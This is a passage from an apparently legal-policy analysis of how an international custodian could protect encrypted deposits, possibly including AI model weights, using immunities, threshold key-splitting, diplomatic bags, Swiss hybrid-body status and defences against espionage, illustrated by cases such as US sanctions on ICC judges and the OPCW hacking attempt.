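A state can put pressure on officials without detaining them, as the United States has done with the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions over the court's efforts to prosecute Americans, or citizens of allies such as Israel that have not accepted its jurisdiction. By August 2026 his administration had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and another member of the prosecution staff, according to ABC News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*.

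The United States says the court has exceeded its powers by pursuing officials from countries that never joined it. The court answers that it can try crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. RTTNews reports that the State Department sanctioned one judge in August 2025 for an official act, a ruling that authorized arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister.

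Functional immunity does not protect the court's judges from US sanctions. The United States has not joined the court or its treaty on immunities, and it can impose sanctions without putting anyone on trial. Even if the Netherlands, as host, keeps all its promises to the judges, it cannot restore their American bank cards.

Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost her credit cards under US sanctions and can never be sure a bank transfer will go through, according to UA.News' *ICC judge Prost calls US sanctions pressure futile*. She said she and other judges had also lost their Google, iCloud and Amazon accounts. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Banks outside the United States may also turn sanctioned people away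 because they fear losing access to the American financial system.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. Temporary licences let Americans keep dealing with it for some purposes, and the broadest expires on 7 April 2027, as National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains. Another licence, with no end date, covers cloud storage, software and cybersecurity. None of the licences covers individually sanctioned officials, so an American company may be able to run the court's servers but not provide accounts to half its judges.

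The court said in August that threats against judges put the international legal order at risk, and that it would continue to work independently and impartially. Prost and two other judges have sued the US government. The court has also replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries early, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). Diplomats were discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle its money.

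The judges have shown no public sign of giving in, and the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte opened on 30 November. The court's member states seem less resolute, and some of their diplomats have discussed ending its power to prosecute sitting heads of state. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the six-month licence an ultimatum to those governments. A custodian could face the same problem if its staff refused to open the store but its member states voted to change its rules.

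### A key-holder ordered to unlock a store

Suppose a Swiss prosecutor orders a foreign employee of a custodian in Basel to unlock an encrypted store. If the custodian is covered by a clause like Article 14, a Swiss court should not punish her for refusing on her employer's instructions. If the custodian waived her immunity, she could face trial, but the store's contents could still be protected separately as archives or property.

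A staff member who holds keys would be in more danger in her home country than in the host state, because a headquarters agreement binds only the host and her own state may owe her no immunity at all. Many states can lawfully demand a password. In Britain, refusing an order to decrypt data can bring up to five years in prison in a national security case, and the order can require the recipient to keep it secret. A custodian therefore needs immunity for its key-holders in the states where they live, travel and hold citizenship, as well as in the host state.

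The custodian could also keep the keys on devices that never leave its premises, so that an employee abroad has nothing to hand over. But this would put everything needed to open the store in a building that the host's police can surround.

### Splitting the key

Threshold key control avoids relying on one person or building. In a three-of-five split, five people each hold a share of the decryption key. Any three can unlock the store together, but two shares reveal nothing about the key.

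A state must therefore compel three holders to open the store. A state that wants to keep it shut must also stop three, because the other two cannot open it. More generally, if *k* of *n* holders must act together, a state must compel *k* of them to open the store or stop *n* − *k* + 1 to keep it shut.

We assume that a state can put strong pressure on anyone living on its territory and on its own nationals abroad, whose passports and relatives it may control. Our example has five key holders from five different countries, one of which is the host.

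| Where the holders live | Holders the host can reach | Most holders any other state can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Each in their own country | 1 | 1 |
| Each in a different one of the other holders' countries | 2 | 2 |
| Three in the host state, including its own national; two in their own countries | 3 | 1 |

If every key holder lives in their home country, no state can open or block the store without help from at least two others. Scattering the holders abroad is less safe, because each is then exposed to two states, and two governments working together could usually reach three holders. Founders should therefore count close allies as a single state.

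If three of the five holders live in the host state, the host can open or block the store alone, even if all five have different nationalities. If those three were foreigners and the host's own national lived abroad, the host could reach all four. Having three holders in the host state is also the most convenient arrangement, since staff tend to live near their office, so a custodian would have to forbid it in its rules.

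Blocking the store is easier than opening it, because a detained holder who refuses to talk still cannot help unlock it. The host could block the store by detaining three of the five holders, but would have to force all three to cooperate to open it. A custodian more afraid of theft could require four holders to open the store, but a state could then block it by stopping two. If two were enough to open it, a state would have to stop four to block it. Requiring four of seven holders makes both harder than requiring three of five, since a state would need four holders for either purpose.

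The custodian can also recover from an arrest if it acts quickly. While three holders remain free, they can issue new shares to replacements and erase their old ones, which makes the detained holders' shares useless. The holders should not combine their shares on one computer in the host state, because whoever seized it at that moment could copy the whole key. Some systems avoid this by letting each holder do part of the decryption separately.

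Unlike an arrested holder, a sanctioned holder can still use her share unless she keeps it on a service that closes her account, so sanctions on all five holders might not block the store. The host can block it without acting against any of the holders, by cutting the power or removing the machines. As with cloud storage, the best safeguard is a second copy in another country.

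## Diplomatic bags and state property in transit

A depositor must send its property to the custodian, and may later want it returned or a second copy stored abroad. In transit, the property is outside the custodian's protected building and may cross states that have made no commitments to the custodian. The best-known protection for property in transit is the diplomatic bag, a sealed package that a government and its embassies use to send each other documents and equipment.

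### What makes a package a diplomatic bag

Under Article 27 of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law, 1961), the diplomatic bag "shall not be opened or detained". A package qualifies only if it bears visible external marks of its character. According to *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier* (Denza, 2021), these are in practice labels showing origin and destination, and official seals or locks. The treaty sets no size limit, and a modern US diplomatic bag can fill a shipping pallet, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association.

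The bag may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use, which can include bulky equipment such as cipher machines. The sending state's regulations define official use, although Denza says they should take account of the other state's import and export laws. The U.S. Department of State's *Pouch Contents* (2007) barred cash and anything illegal to export from the sending country or import into the receiving one. Under those rules, an American embassy could not use its bag to send a drive whose export was banned.

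The receiving state has no way to check the contents of a diplomatic bag. Denza writes that the drafters put the ban on opening the bag before the limit on its contents so that nobody could argue that a misused bag loses its protection.

A courier can travel with the bag. He carries a document that states his status and the number of packages, and the authorities may not arrest him. A government can also entrust the bag to the captain of a commercial flight. The captain does not become a courier, but the embassy may send someone to collect the bag from him "directly and freely".

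### Scanning and suspect bags

Article 27 does not mention X-rays. Read literally, it allows them, because a scan does not open the bag and need not detain it for long. *The Diplomatic Bag* (1989), an American law review article, cites a 1986 student note that took this view. The argument against scanning is that the ban on opening exists to keep the contents confidential, and a good enough scanner can reveal them as well as opening the bag would.

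In 1989 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts treaties on general questions of law, adopted draft articles on diplomatic couriers and bags. Article 28 exempts the diplomatic bag from examination "directly or through electronic or other technical devices". The commission noted that only the most developed states had the best scanning equipment. It still allowed officials to inspect the outside of a bag to confirm that it is a diplomatic bag, and to use sniffer dogs if they suspect drugs.

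Governments never turned the draft into a treaty, and the General Assembly closed the subject in 1995. Denza criticizes much of the draft but thinks Article 28 correctly reflected what states were doing and helped settle the question of scanning. Airlines are not parties to the convention, and they can refuse to carry a bag that has not been screened. The U.S. Department of State (2007) X-rayed its own parcels before they were loaded onto aircraft, following American aviation rules.

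An ordinary X-ray shows that a bag contains a computer drive but not what data the drive holds. For a custodian, the greater risk is therefore that officials learn the drive is there and find a reason to hold it.

Consular bags have weaker protection than diplomatic bags. If officials have serious reason to suspect misuse, they may ask a representative of the sending state to open the bag in front of them. If the sending state refuses, the bag goes back unopened. The International Law Commission considered extending this rule to diplomatic bags but decided against it.

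Some states claimed a similar power anyway when they joined the convention. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), which lists 193 parties, records that Kuwait, Libya and Saudi Arabia reserved the right to request that a bag be opened and to return it if the request is refused. Bahrain reserved the right to open a bag itself if it has serious grounds to suspect contraband, and Qatar also claimed a right to open bags in some cases. Australia, Japan and the Soviet Union were among those that rejected such reservations as invalid, but a shipper might still prefer to avoid transit through Qatar.

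Returning a suspect bag unopened is a reasonable compromise, because it delays the sender without revealing what the bag contains. If officials could open any bag they suspected, the secrecy of every bag would depend on the judgment of the people it is meant to be kept secret from.

### Bags that officials opened or obstructed

In July 1984 kidnappers in London drugged Umaru Dikko, a former Nigerian minister whom Nigeria's new military government accused of corruption, and put him in a crate. British officials opened the crate at Stansted airport before it could leave on a Nigerian government plane. They did not regard it as a diplomatic bag because, as Denza notes, it had no official seals. British ministers later said that the duty to save a life would have justified opening it in any case. That exception would not help a state that wanted to read a drive, but a clerk's mistake in sealing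 or labelling the drive's container can remove its protection.

Officials have also opened bags without such a reason. In March 2000, during a quarrel between Britain and Zimbabwe, Zimbabwean officials at Harare airport opened a British diplomatic consignment weighing several tonnes. Britain recalled its high commissioner for consultations. In November 2013, Spanish police opened British official bags at the border with Gibraltar, a British territory that Spain claims. Britain protested, and reported that Spain had explained the incident and promised not to repeat it. A protest may deter future searches, but it does not undo the disclosure of anything officials have already seen or copied.

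A state can also obstruct a bag without touching it. In July 2025, during a wider dispute with Algeria, France restricted Algerian diplomats' access to the areas of Paris airports where they collected bags from aircraft. The Algerian Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the French interior ministry had done this without the French foreign ministry's knowledge. Two days later, after France extended the restriction to consulates, Algeria withdrew the French embassy's access passes, according to the Algerian ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2025). Dispatch Risk's *Algeria* (2025) reports that on 11 August Algeria rejected a temporary procedure France had proposed.

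In a letter circulated at the United Nations, Algeria relied on the right to collect a diplomatic bag "directly and freely" and on a 1974 consular treaty with France. Algeria has a good case on access, because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not make an embassy's collection of a bag subject to "arrangement with the appropriate authorities". A 1975 convention on states' missions to international organizations does include that condition (Gesetzblatt, East Germany, 1977). Algeria's claim to permanent airport badges is weaker, because an escort to the aircraft might also satisfy Article 27 of the 1961 convention.

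Algeria could retaliate within days because French bags also pass through Algiers. A custodian would need a member state to retaliate for it.

### Transit states and organizations' bags

Article 40 of the 1961 convention requires transit states to give a diplomatic bag the same protection as the receiving state must give it. They must also protect a courier, provided he has any visa he needs. These duties apply even if an emergency, such as a forced landing, brings the bag to a country outside the planned route. But a state that has reserved a right to open bags could argue that its transit duty is no stricter than its duty as a receiving state.

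Article 40 covers states' bags, so an international organization needs its own source of protection. Section 10 of the General Convention covers the UN's couriers and bags, and the Convention binds every party, including states that a UN bag only passes through. But section 10 refers to "correspondence", and a customs officer might say that a box of computer drives is not correspondence.

Article 5 of the headquarters agreement between the BIS and Switzerland allows "correspondence, including data media" to travel by protected courier or bag. Article 12 gives the bank's directors and the representatives of its member central banks a similar right to use couriers or bags for documents and correspondence while they are on bank business in Switzerland.

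In 1982 Austria told the United Nations that it had agreed to courier and bag clauses with four organizations, including the oil exporters' group OPEC, but those clauses do not oblige Germany to let an OPEC bag through. Even a short journey can raise the problem, because Basel's airport is on French soil, although a treaty gives Switzerland a customs area there. The International Law Commission drafted an optional protocol to extend its rules to the bags of worldwide organizations, including bags in transit, but the protocol lapsed with the rest of the draft. A new custodian would have to negotiate with each state on its usual routes, as the IAEA did for its uranium.

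A depositor state can avoid some of this by using its own bag. It could send a drive to its embassy in Bern under Articles 27 and 40, and a diplomat could then drive it to Basel in an embassy car, which is immune from search. This approach is open to challenge because a drive meant for a custodian may not count as an article for the embassy's official use. The depositor could strengthen its position by making the embassy formally responsible for the deposit.

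### State property outside a bag

Most state property travels without seals or couriers. In October 2012 the *Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship, called at the Ghanaian port of Tema. NML Capital, one of the funds that had pursued Argentina's reserves in Basel and New York, persuaded a court in Accra to hold the ship. The judge relied on the broad waiver of immunity in Argentina's bonds.

Argentina went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea on 14 November. A month later, the tribunal unanimously ordered Ghana to release the ship at once. It reasoned that a warship expresses the sovereignty of its flag state and is immune under general international law even in a foreign port. The ship sailed on 19 December, and in June 2013 Ghana's Supreme Court held that the judge should never have detained it.

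Argentina lost the use of its ship for more than ten weeks even though the rule on warships was clear. It might have waited far longer if both states had not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets the tribunal issue urgent orders before arbitrators are appointed to hear the main dispute. A custodian's transit agreements could provide for a standing judge with the same power.

Switzerland acted much faster in November 2005. Swiss authorities stopped trucks in Basel and Geneva and seized 54 paintings that were returning to Moscow's Pushkin Museum from an exhibition in Martigny. They did so at the request of Noga, a Geneva company with an arbitration award against Russia for tens of millions of dollars. Mahon and Jeannerat, in *L'exécution des jugements et la « raison d'Etat »*, write that the Federal Council, under pressure from Russia, had the seizure lifted within hours.

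The council used an emergency power under the Swiss constitution, which lets it act when the country's interests require. Mahon and Jeannerat point out that the council intervened in a judicial procedure outside its competence and harmed a creditor with an enforceable award. A law that took effect in 2011 limited such measures but gave the people they affect no right to go to court.

The case is only partly reassuring for depositors, because a government that can override its courts to release a foreign state's property can also override them to destroy something it considers too dangerous to keep. Investigators in a criminal case had seized documents on building nuclear weapons, and in November 2007 the council used its emergency powers to destroy the documents.

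In March 2026 Hungary stopped two armoured vehicles taking cash and gold from Austria to Oschadbank, a Ukrainian state-owned bank, and detained the seven employees travelling with them. Hungary said it suspected money laundering, and Ukraine accused Hungary of theft. The two governments were already quarrelling over a halted oil pipeline. Hungary expelled the employees the next day but kept the cargo. Article 40 did not protect the shipment because it was not a diplomatic bag, and a state-owned commercial bank has a weaker claim to immunity than a central bank.

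### Sending a file instead

A custodian of digital material can avoid airports by sending an encrypted file over a network. Speed is seldom an obstacle. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. That is about the size of an AI model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each.

The 1961 convention protects coded official messages as well as bags, both in the receiving state and in transit. But an embassy needs the receiving state's consent to install a wireless transmitter, so it cannot simply bypass the local network. Export controls can also apply to a file sent electronically, not only to a drive in a suitcase.

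| | Encrypted drive in a bag | Encrypted file over a network |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applies | Articles 27 and 40 for a state's bag; an organization's own treaties for its bag | Articles 27 and 40 for a state's messages to and from its embassies; an organization's own treaties for its messages |
| Who can delay it | Customs, airport security, the airline, and any state where the plane lands | Network companies and the governments that control them, though the sender can often use another route |
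| Who can copy it unseen | Someone who has the bag alone and can replace the seals | Anyone with access to a cable or router on the route |

The ban on detaining a diplomatic bag matters as much as the ban on opening it, because copying two terabytes from a fast drive takes little more than an hour. Good seals give the sender a chance of noticing that a bag has been opened, but when data is sent over a network, the sender will probably never know that someone has copied it, or in which country. Denza observes that governments now worry more about the interception of electronic messages than about the secret opening of bags.

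In either case, a thief can keep the encrypted copy for years in case the key leaks or someone finds a way to read the file without it. The custodian should therefore never send the key with the file. A good arrangement is to send the file by network and the key by bag, because a key is short enough to fit on a card and a courier can keep it in sight throughout the journey. If the key is split, each share can go with a different courier through different countries. If officials detain a courier, the custodian can encrypt the file again with a new key, but anyone who copied the first version could still open it with enough of the old shares. The couriers should therefore deliver all the shares before the custodian sends the file.

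## Bodies not founded by treaty

A new custodian might start as a private-law body and seek immunities afterwards, because a lawyer can set up a Swiss foundation in weeks while states can take years to negotiate a treaty. Several well-known organizations have done this. Lawyers often call them hybrid bodies, because private members or funders help run them but states treat them partly as intergovernmental organizations.

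A host state can grant a body immunities in a headquarters agreement, usually under a general statute that defines who qualifies. A government can also name the body in an order, as presidents do under the US International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, and states can later write a treaty for it. Until the body has its own immunities, it can rely on those of an established organization. From 2002 to the end of 2008, staff of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for health programmes in poorer countries, had immunities through an agreement with the World Health Organization.

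### The Swiss categories

Under the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007), an organization that wants immunities must have an office or activities in Switzerland, serve a non-profit purpose of international value, and work in international relations. Its presence must also be of special interest to Switzerland. The Act then divides organizations into categories, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007) sets out what each can receive. The main ones are:

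| Category | Further conditions | What it can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental organization | None | Every immunity and privilege in the Act |
| International institution | A structure like an intergovernmental organization's, governmental functions, and international recognition | Every immunity and privilege in the Act |
| Quasi-governmental organization | A majority of states or public bodies among its members, a similar structure, and operations in at least two states | Inviolable archives, tax exemptions, and freedom to hold and move funds and other movable assets |
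| Other international body | Close work with states or international organizations on their tasks, a key role in its field, and wide recognition | Up to everything in the Act, but only by way of exception |
| International NGO | Members from several countries and charitable or public-interest aims | No immunities, though it may receive subsidies |

The full list of immunities includes inviolable premises, property and archives, and immunity from suit and execution. Treaty secretariats and international courts can also receive all of them.

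A custodian whose members were mostly central banks might look like a quasi-governmental organization, which could not get inviolable premises or immunity from execution. Its founders should aim for it to qualify as an international institution instead. This would not necessarily require a treaty, because the Act also accepts recognition in a policy document adopted by a group of states. A joint declaration by the first depositors might be enough.

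The Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Les 46 organisations et secrétariats en Suisse* (2025) lists 28 bodies with headquarters agreements. The others have narrower arrangements, some covering only tax.

### The Red Cross and the duty to testify

The ICRC, the Red Cross body with the data delegation in Luxembourg, is an association under Swiss private law. It has no member states, and its governing assembly consists of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens who choose new members themselves. But the Geneva Conventions, treaties to protect victims of war that almost every state has joined, give it tasks of its own. For example, its delegates may visit prisoners of war and talk to them without witnesses.

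The Conventions do not grant the ICRC immunities, so it has had to obtain them from one government at a time. Its March 1993 agreement with Switzerland, amended in November 2020, makes the ICRC's premises and archives inviolable and gives it immunity from suit and execution, although employees can still sue it over their jobs. In the United States, Congress passed a special provision so that President Reagan could extend the 1945 Act to the ICRC in 1988.

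The ICRC also has unusually strong protection from having to testify. In *Prosecutor v Simić*, prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wanted a former ICRC interpreter to describe what he had learned while working for it. In July 1999, the judges refused to hear him. They reasoned that governments let the ICRC into their prisons because it keeps what it sees confidential, and that states had accepted this confidentiality when they joined the Geneva Conventions. They concluded that customary law gives the ICRC an absolute right to withhold such information. The right belongs to the organization, so a former employee cannot waive it. Judge David Hunt disagreed that the right was absolute and would have weighed it against the needs of a fair trial.

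The International Criminal Court's rules later adopted much the same protection. If the court thinks ICRC information is very important to a case, it must consult the ICRC but cannot compel disclosure.

A new custodian could not simply claim the same right, because the tribunal relied on the ICRC's long practice and on treaties with nearly universal membership. A new body would have neither, so it would need an express clause protecting its staff from orders to testify, in every country whose courts might call them.

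### The Global Fund in Switzerland

The Global Fund's founders made it a Swiss foundation in 2002 so that it could work quickly, according to the fund's *Headquarters Agreement signed with Swiss Government* (2004). Its board includes donor and recipient governments, non-governmental organizations, companies, and communities affected by AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

Switzerland signed its headquarters agreement with the Global Fund on 13 December 2004, and it took effect the same day. The agreement makes the Fund's premises inviolable, whoever owns the building. Its archives are also inviolable, including data storage media in its possession anywhere. Property that the Fund owns or uses "for its purposes" is immune from confiscation and, with a few exceptions, from seizure, wherever it is and whoever holds it. A custodian with the same wording would have to argue that storing a deposit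 counts as using it, so it should ask for the agreement to name deposits.

The agreement has two other weaknesses for depositors. Article 27 is a national security clause like those in the BIS's agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Article 29 sends disputes to three arbitrators but provides no way to appoint one if Switzerland or the Fund refuses to name its own. The President of the International Court of Justice can step in only to choose the chair. Switzerland could therefore stall a case in a way that the Netherlands cannot under its agreement for the UN's data centre.

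The Fund's status in the United States also required special legislation, because of the 1945 Act's condition on US participation. The U.S. Code provision *Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria; extension of privileges* lets the President treat the Fund as if it met that condition. President George W. Bush designated the Fund in January 2006 (Jus Cogens 2006). The Act's usual terms apply, so a president can withdraw the designation.

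### Fifteen years of asking

The Global Fund also needed protection in the countries where it spends money. In December 2009 its board urged states to grant immunities through their own laws, by joining a new treaty, or both (Global Fund (2009)). Moldova was the first to sign the treaty, in September 2010, according to the Global Fund (2010). The treaty needed ten ratifications to enter into force. Senegal provided the tenth only in March 2019, and the treaty entered into force the following month.

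The United Nations' *Agreement on privileges and immunities of the Global Fund* (2009) reproduces much of the 1947 convention on the UN's specialized agencies, including the protection for documents that an organization only holds. It also fills the gap in the Swiss agreement's arbitration rules by letting the President of the International Court of Justice name an arbitrator for a side that has not done so within two months of the other. It omits the 1947 rule that premises are inviolable. This matters little to the Fund, which has no offices in the countries it supports, but a custodian that copied the treaty would have no such rule for its vault. Half of the first ten parties attached reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts.

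By April 2025, 30 countries had granted the Global Fund immunities, through the treaty or in other ways, and seven more had signed agreements but not ratified them, according to the Fund's *Annual Report on Privileges and Immunities*. The Fund has financed programmes in more than 100 countries. The report describes one government where every relevant ministry agreed and a cabinet paper was ready, but progress stalled after the Fund's team left. Elsewhere, officials changed and negotiations had to start again.

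Since June 2023, the Fund has sped up the process of securing immunities by offering bilateral agreements, which some governments can approve faster than a multilateral treaty. It has also negotiated immunities together with revised grant terms, which gives it leverage that a custodian with no grants to offer would not have.

Switzerland and the United States are the only wealthy countries on the list. Large donors such as France, Germany and Japan are missing, although the Fund could face lawsuits there too. The Fund maintains that it is an international organization under international law although no treaty founded it, and has obtained supporting opinions from Michael Reisman of Yale in 2009 and Jan Klabbers in 2024. A court might agree and still find no immunity, because customary law on the point is unsettled. A more practical safeguard for the Fund's money is that the World Bank, which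 has treaty protection of its own, holds donors' contributions as trustee.

### Gavi and the Afghan Fund

Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, is also a Swiss foundation. Its board includes governments, UN agencies, vaccine manufacturers and the Gates Foundation. Switzerland signed an agreement with it on 23 June 2009, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's *List of the organizations with which Switzerland has concluded an agreement* (2024). Gavi was the first body to qualify as an international institution under the 2007 Act, so having private board members does not rule out the Act's fullest protection. Unlike the Global Fund, Gavi has no multilateral treaty on its immunities, so outside Switzerland it has only those that individual governments grant.

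The Fund for the Afghan People, or Afghan Fund, comes closer to custody because it holds a state's reserves. The United States froze about $7 billion belonging to Afghanistan's central bank after the Taliban took power in August 2021. In 2022, about half of it went to the Afghan Fund, a new Swiss foundation. According to SIGAR, the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, the transfer relied on a Treasury licence and on instructions from two Afghans whom the State Department had selected.

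The foundation keeps its account at the BIS, and its trustees decide by consensus how to spend the money, Swissinfo reported. Switzerland granted the foundation immunities on 1 February 2024 to protect its assets there, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council signs agreement on privileges and immunities* (2024). For more than a year before that, the money had only the protection of a BIS account. A new custodian could use the same interim arrangement for money or gold, but the BIS has no comparable service for computer files.

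The Afghan case also shows that a foundation's immunity protects whoever controls the foundation. The trustees are supposed to keep the Taliban, who have run the Afghan central bank since 2021, from getting the money. That may be the right outcome for Afghans, but a depositor should specify in its contract who can give instructions if its government falls.

### Grants that one government can reverse

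The Swiss government can revoke immunities or cancel an agreement if it finds abuse, under Article 31 of the Act. It may not need to show abuse, since either side can end the Global Fund's agreement on two years' notice without any other state's consent. Switzerland's promises about the BIS's charter are much harder to withdraw, because it made them to other governments.

At least one such agreement has ended recently. SITA, a company that airlines own and use for their communications, signed its agreement with Switzerland in 1992 on the same two-year notice terms. According to the FDFA's register, the agreement was due to end on 30 June 2025, but the register does not record which side gave notice.

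Governments also made new grants. In December 2025 Switzerland signed agreements with the International Finance Facility for Education and with Justice Rapid Response, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland concludes two new status agreements with organisations active in International Geneva* (2025). Britain passed a law in 2025 that lets ministers grant immunities by order to the ICRC and to the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, a London charity that had considered moving abroad if it did not get them. President Trump issued his order for the Board of Peace in January 2026.

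No government is known to have stripped a hybrid body of its immunities as a punishment in those two years. But the American withdrawals of January 2026 may have indirectly weakened some grants of immunity. One withdrawal was from the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which has both governments and private groups as members and has had limited immunities in the United States since 1996. The 1945 Act requires the United States to participate in a body that receives immunities under it, so a court could now ask whether the country still participates in the Union.

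### Immunity for private boards

Critics object that immunity removes the last check on a privately governed body. Democratic governments on the board of an intergovernmental organization answer to their parliaments, but a company's representative answers to the company. Under the Global Fund's Swiss agreement, every board member has immunity for official acts. A board member from a drug company could vote on spending that affects her industry, and a Swiss court could not hear a claim against her over that vote unless the board's chair waived her immunity.

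Host states can limit the privileges and immunities they grant these bodies. Switzerland's agreement with the International Olympic Committee, for example, deals mainly with tax and staffing and does not give the committee immunity from suit. Hosts can also insist on a way to settle private claims, as Article 28 of the Swiss Act requires.

In practice that duty can be weak. The Global Fund's agreement requires it to provide "appropriate methods of settlement" but not an independent tribunal. Its immunity has an exception for enforcing arbitration awards, but only those from disputes with Switzerland about the agreement itself. A supplier that won an arbitration against the Fund could not enforce the award unless the Fund waived its immunity. The critics are therefore right about some existing grants of immunity, but a host could require more than those grants do.

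A host state's power to revoke immunities is also a check on abuse, but depositors fear it. A custodian could reduce this conflict by accepting lawsuits over jobs, accidents and ordinary contracts while keeping full immunity for the store. The host would then have less reason to revoke the custodian's immunities.

### What a custodian could get quickly

A custodian set up as a Swiss foundation could probably get an agreement within one to three years. The Afghan Fund waited about 17 months and the Global Fund almost three years. The Federal Council can grant the immunities without a parliamentary vote, but it must consult the organization's home canton and the neighbouring cantons. The agreement could protect the building, the archives and the deposits against Swiss authorities and Swiss creditors from the day of signature.

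The custodian would need the agreement of each foreign state where it wanted protection. The Global Fund's record suggests that a treaty open to all states could take a decade to protect a custodian in even ten countries, and those might not be the countries where it most needs protection.

The Act allows the Federal Council to conclude treaties on immunities, so Switzerland and the first few depositor states could start with a smaller treaty providing that nobody may end the custodian's protection while it still holds deposits. Each depositor would then have its own legal claim against Switzerland, as the governments that signed the BIS convention in 1930 did. The treaty should enter into force as soon as Switzerland and one depositor ratify it, with others free to join later.

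## Espionage against protected organizations

A state that wants an organization's files can also try to copy them in secret. The rules on premises, archives and communications forbid much of this. But the organization may never discover the spying, and if it does, it often cannot prove which state was responsible.

### Why spying breaks the treaties

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether international law forbids peacetime espionage in general. An organization can usually avoid that argument, because the clauses that bar police from its premises also apply to secret agents.

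In the Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* (2021), Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias explain that a member state's hacking can breach several parts of the General Convention at once. Computer networks that run on machines inside UN premises are inviolable, as the premises are. Data can also count as UN property, even on a cloud company's servers, and files can be inviolable archives. They also compare an email to a diplomatic bag, so a state may check the outside for threats but may not read the contents.

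Two of these arguments are weaker than the others, because the rule on premises does not cover a server elsewhere and the comparison with a diplomatic bag stretches a clause about couriers. The UN would also find it harder to challenge the tapping of a cable in the street than hacking. The General Convention does not mention interception, so the UN would have to rely on the protection of its archives and property. A new custodian's treaty should ban interception expressly, as the IAEA's agreement with Austria does.

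States that have not joined the treaty are a further problem. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that customary law binds them too, because so many states have joined the General Convention and later treaties repeat its terms. They also cite a Dutch Supreme Court ruling that an organization can have immunity under unwritten law. But that ruling concerned immunity from lawsuits, not the protection of files, and wide support for the UN's immunities does not show what a state owes a new custodian that it never joined.

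CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, a guide from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, explains that frequent spying on embassies does not mean governments have accepted it as lawful, and does not weaken the duty to respect embassy archives. The same reasoning should apply to organizations, since governments accused of spying on them usually deny it or refuse to comment, and seldom claim a right to do it.

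Section 30 of the General Convention would let the UN take a spying dispute to the International Court of Justice, but no UN body is known to have done so. The best evidence often belongs to another state's intelligence service, which will not want to explain in court how it got the evidence.

### Surveillance by member states

In March 2003 the *Observer* published a leaked memo in which the US National Security Agency asked for British help in spying on UN delegations whose governments had votes in the Security Council on the coming invasion of Iraq. British prosecutors charged Katharine Gun, a translator at the British agency GCHQ, with leaking the memo, but dropped the case in February 2004. The prosecution is good evidence that the memo was genuine, though neither government confirmed what surveillance followed.

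The next day Clare Short, a former British cabinet minister, said that British agents had spied on UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and that she had read transcripts of his conversations. Prime Minister Tony Blair called her irresponsible and would not confirm or deny the claim. The UN replied that such spying would be illegal and should stop. That December, the UN confirmed that workers had found a listening device in a meeting room at its Geneva headquarters. The UN never publicly identified who had planted the device.

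Citing documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had gained access to the UN's internal communications in New York. The magazine also reported that the agency had discovered Chinese spying on the UN and could search the results for useful intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns U.S. against illegal spying on diplomats* (2013). If so, the UN's host state was using another state's spying on the UN as a source of intelligence.

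The UN said it would "reach out" to American officials, as it had after earlier allegations, the Atlanta newspaper AJC reported. Some governments considered a General Assembly resolution condemning NSA spying as a violation of sovereignty, but a diplomat told the news agency IPS (2013) that the United States was lobbying against it. In October, the United States assured the UN that it was not monitoring the organization's communications and would not, but did not say whether it had done so before. The resolution that the Assembly adopted in December dealt with individuals' privacy and did not name the United States.

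In June 2018 the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* and magazine *Profil* reported on a list of about 2,000 targets in Austria that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had monitored between 1999 and 2006. The list included the IAEA, OPEC and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), as well as Austrian ministries and companies. Austria's president and chancellor demanded an explanation, but Germany is not known to have published one.

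If the report is accurate, the legal position differed for each target. Germany had promised the IAEA inviolability in a treaty among the agency's members. Germany was not a member of OPEC, whose agreement with Austria binds only Austria. The OSCE has no founding treaty, so it would have had trouble identifying a promise that Germany had broken. In all three cases, Austria could complain that Germany had violated its sovereignty, but the organizations could not make that complaint themselves.

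### Operations that the host stopped

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers who had parked a car carrying hacking equipment beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW was then examining the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England, for which Britain blamed Russia. The four men had diplomatic passports, and the Netherlands put them on a plane to Moscow the same day.

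Dutch officials kept the men's equipment and published an unusually detailed account in October. Russia called the visit routine. The United States charged the four officers, and the European Union sanctioned them in 2020. None of them is known to have stood trial. This is the best-documented case of spying on a protected organization, partly because the host state had physical evidence and wanted to publish it.

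Dutch intelligence stopped a man who arrived in April 2022 for an internship at the International Criminal Court. He carried Brazilian papers, but the Dutch identified him as a Russian military intelligence officer and sent him back to Brazil. A court there jailed him for using false documents, an offence much easier to prove than spying on an organization in another country.

### Intrusions without a named culprit

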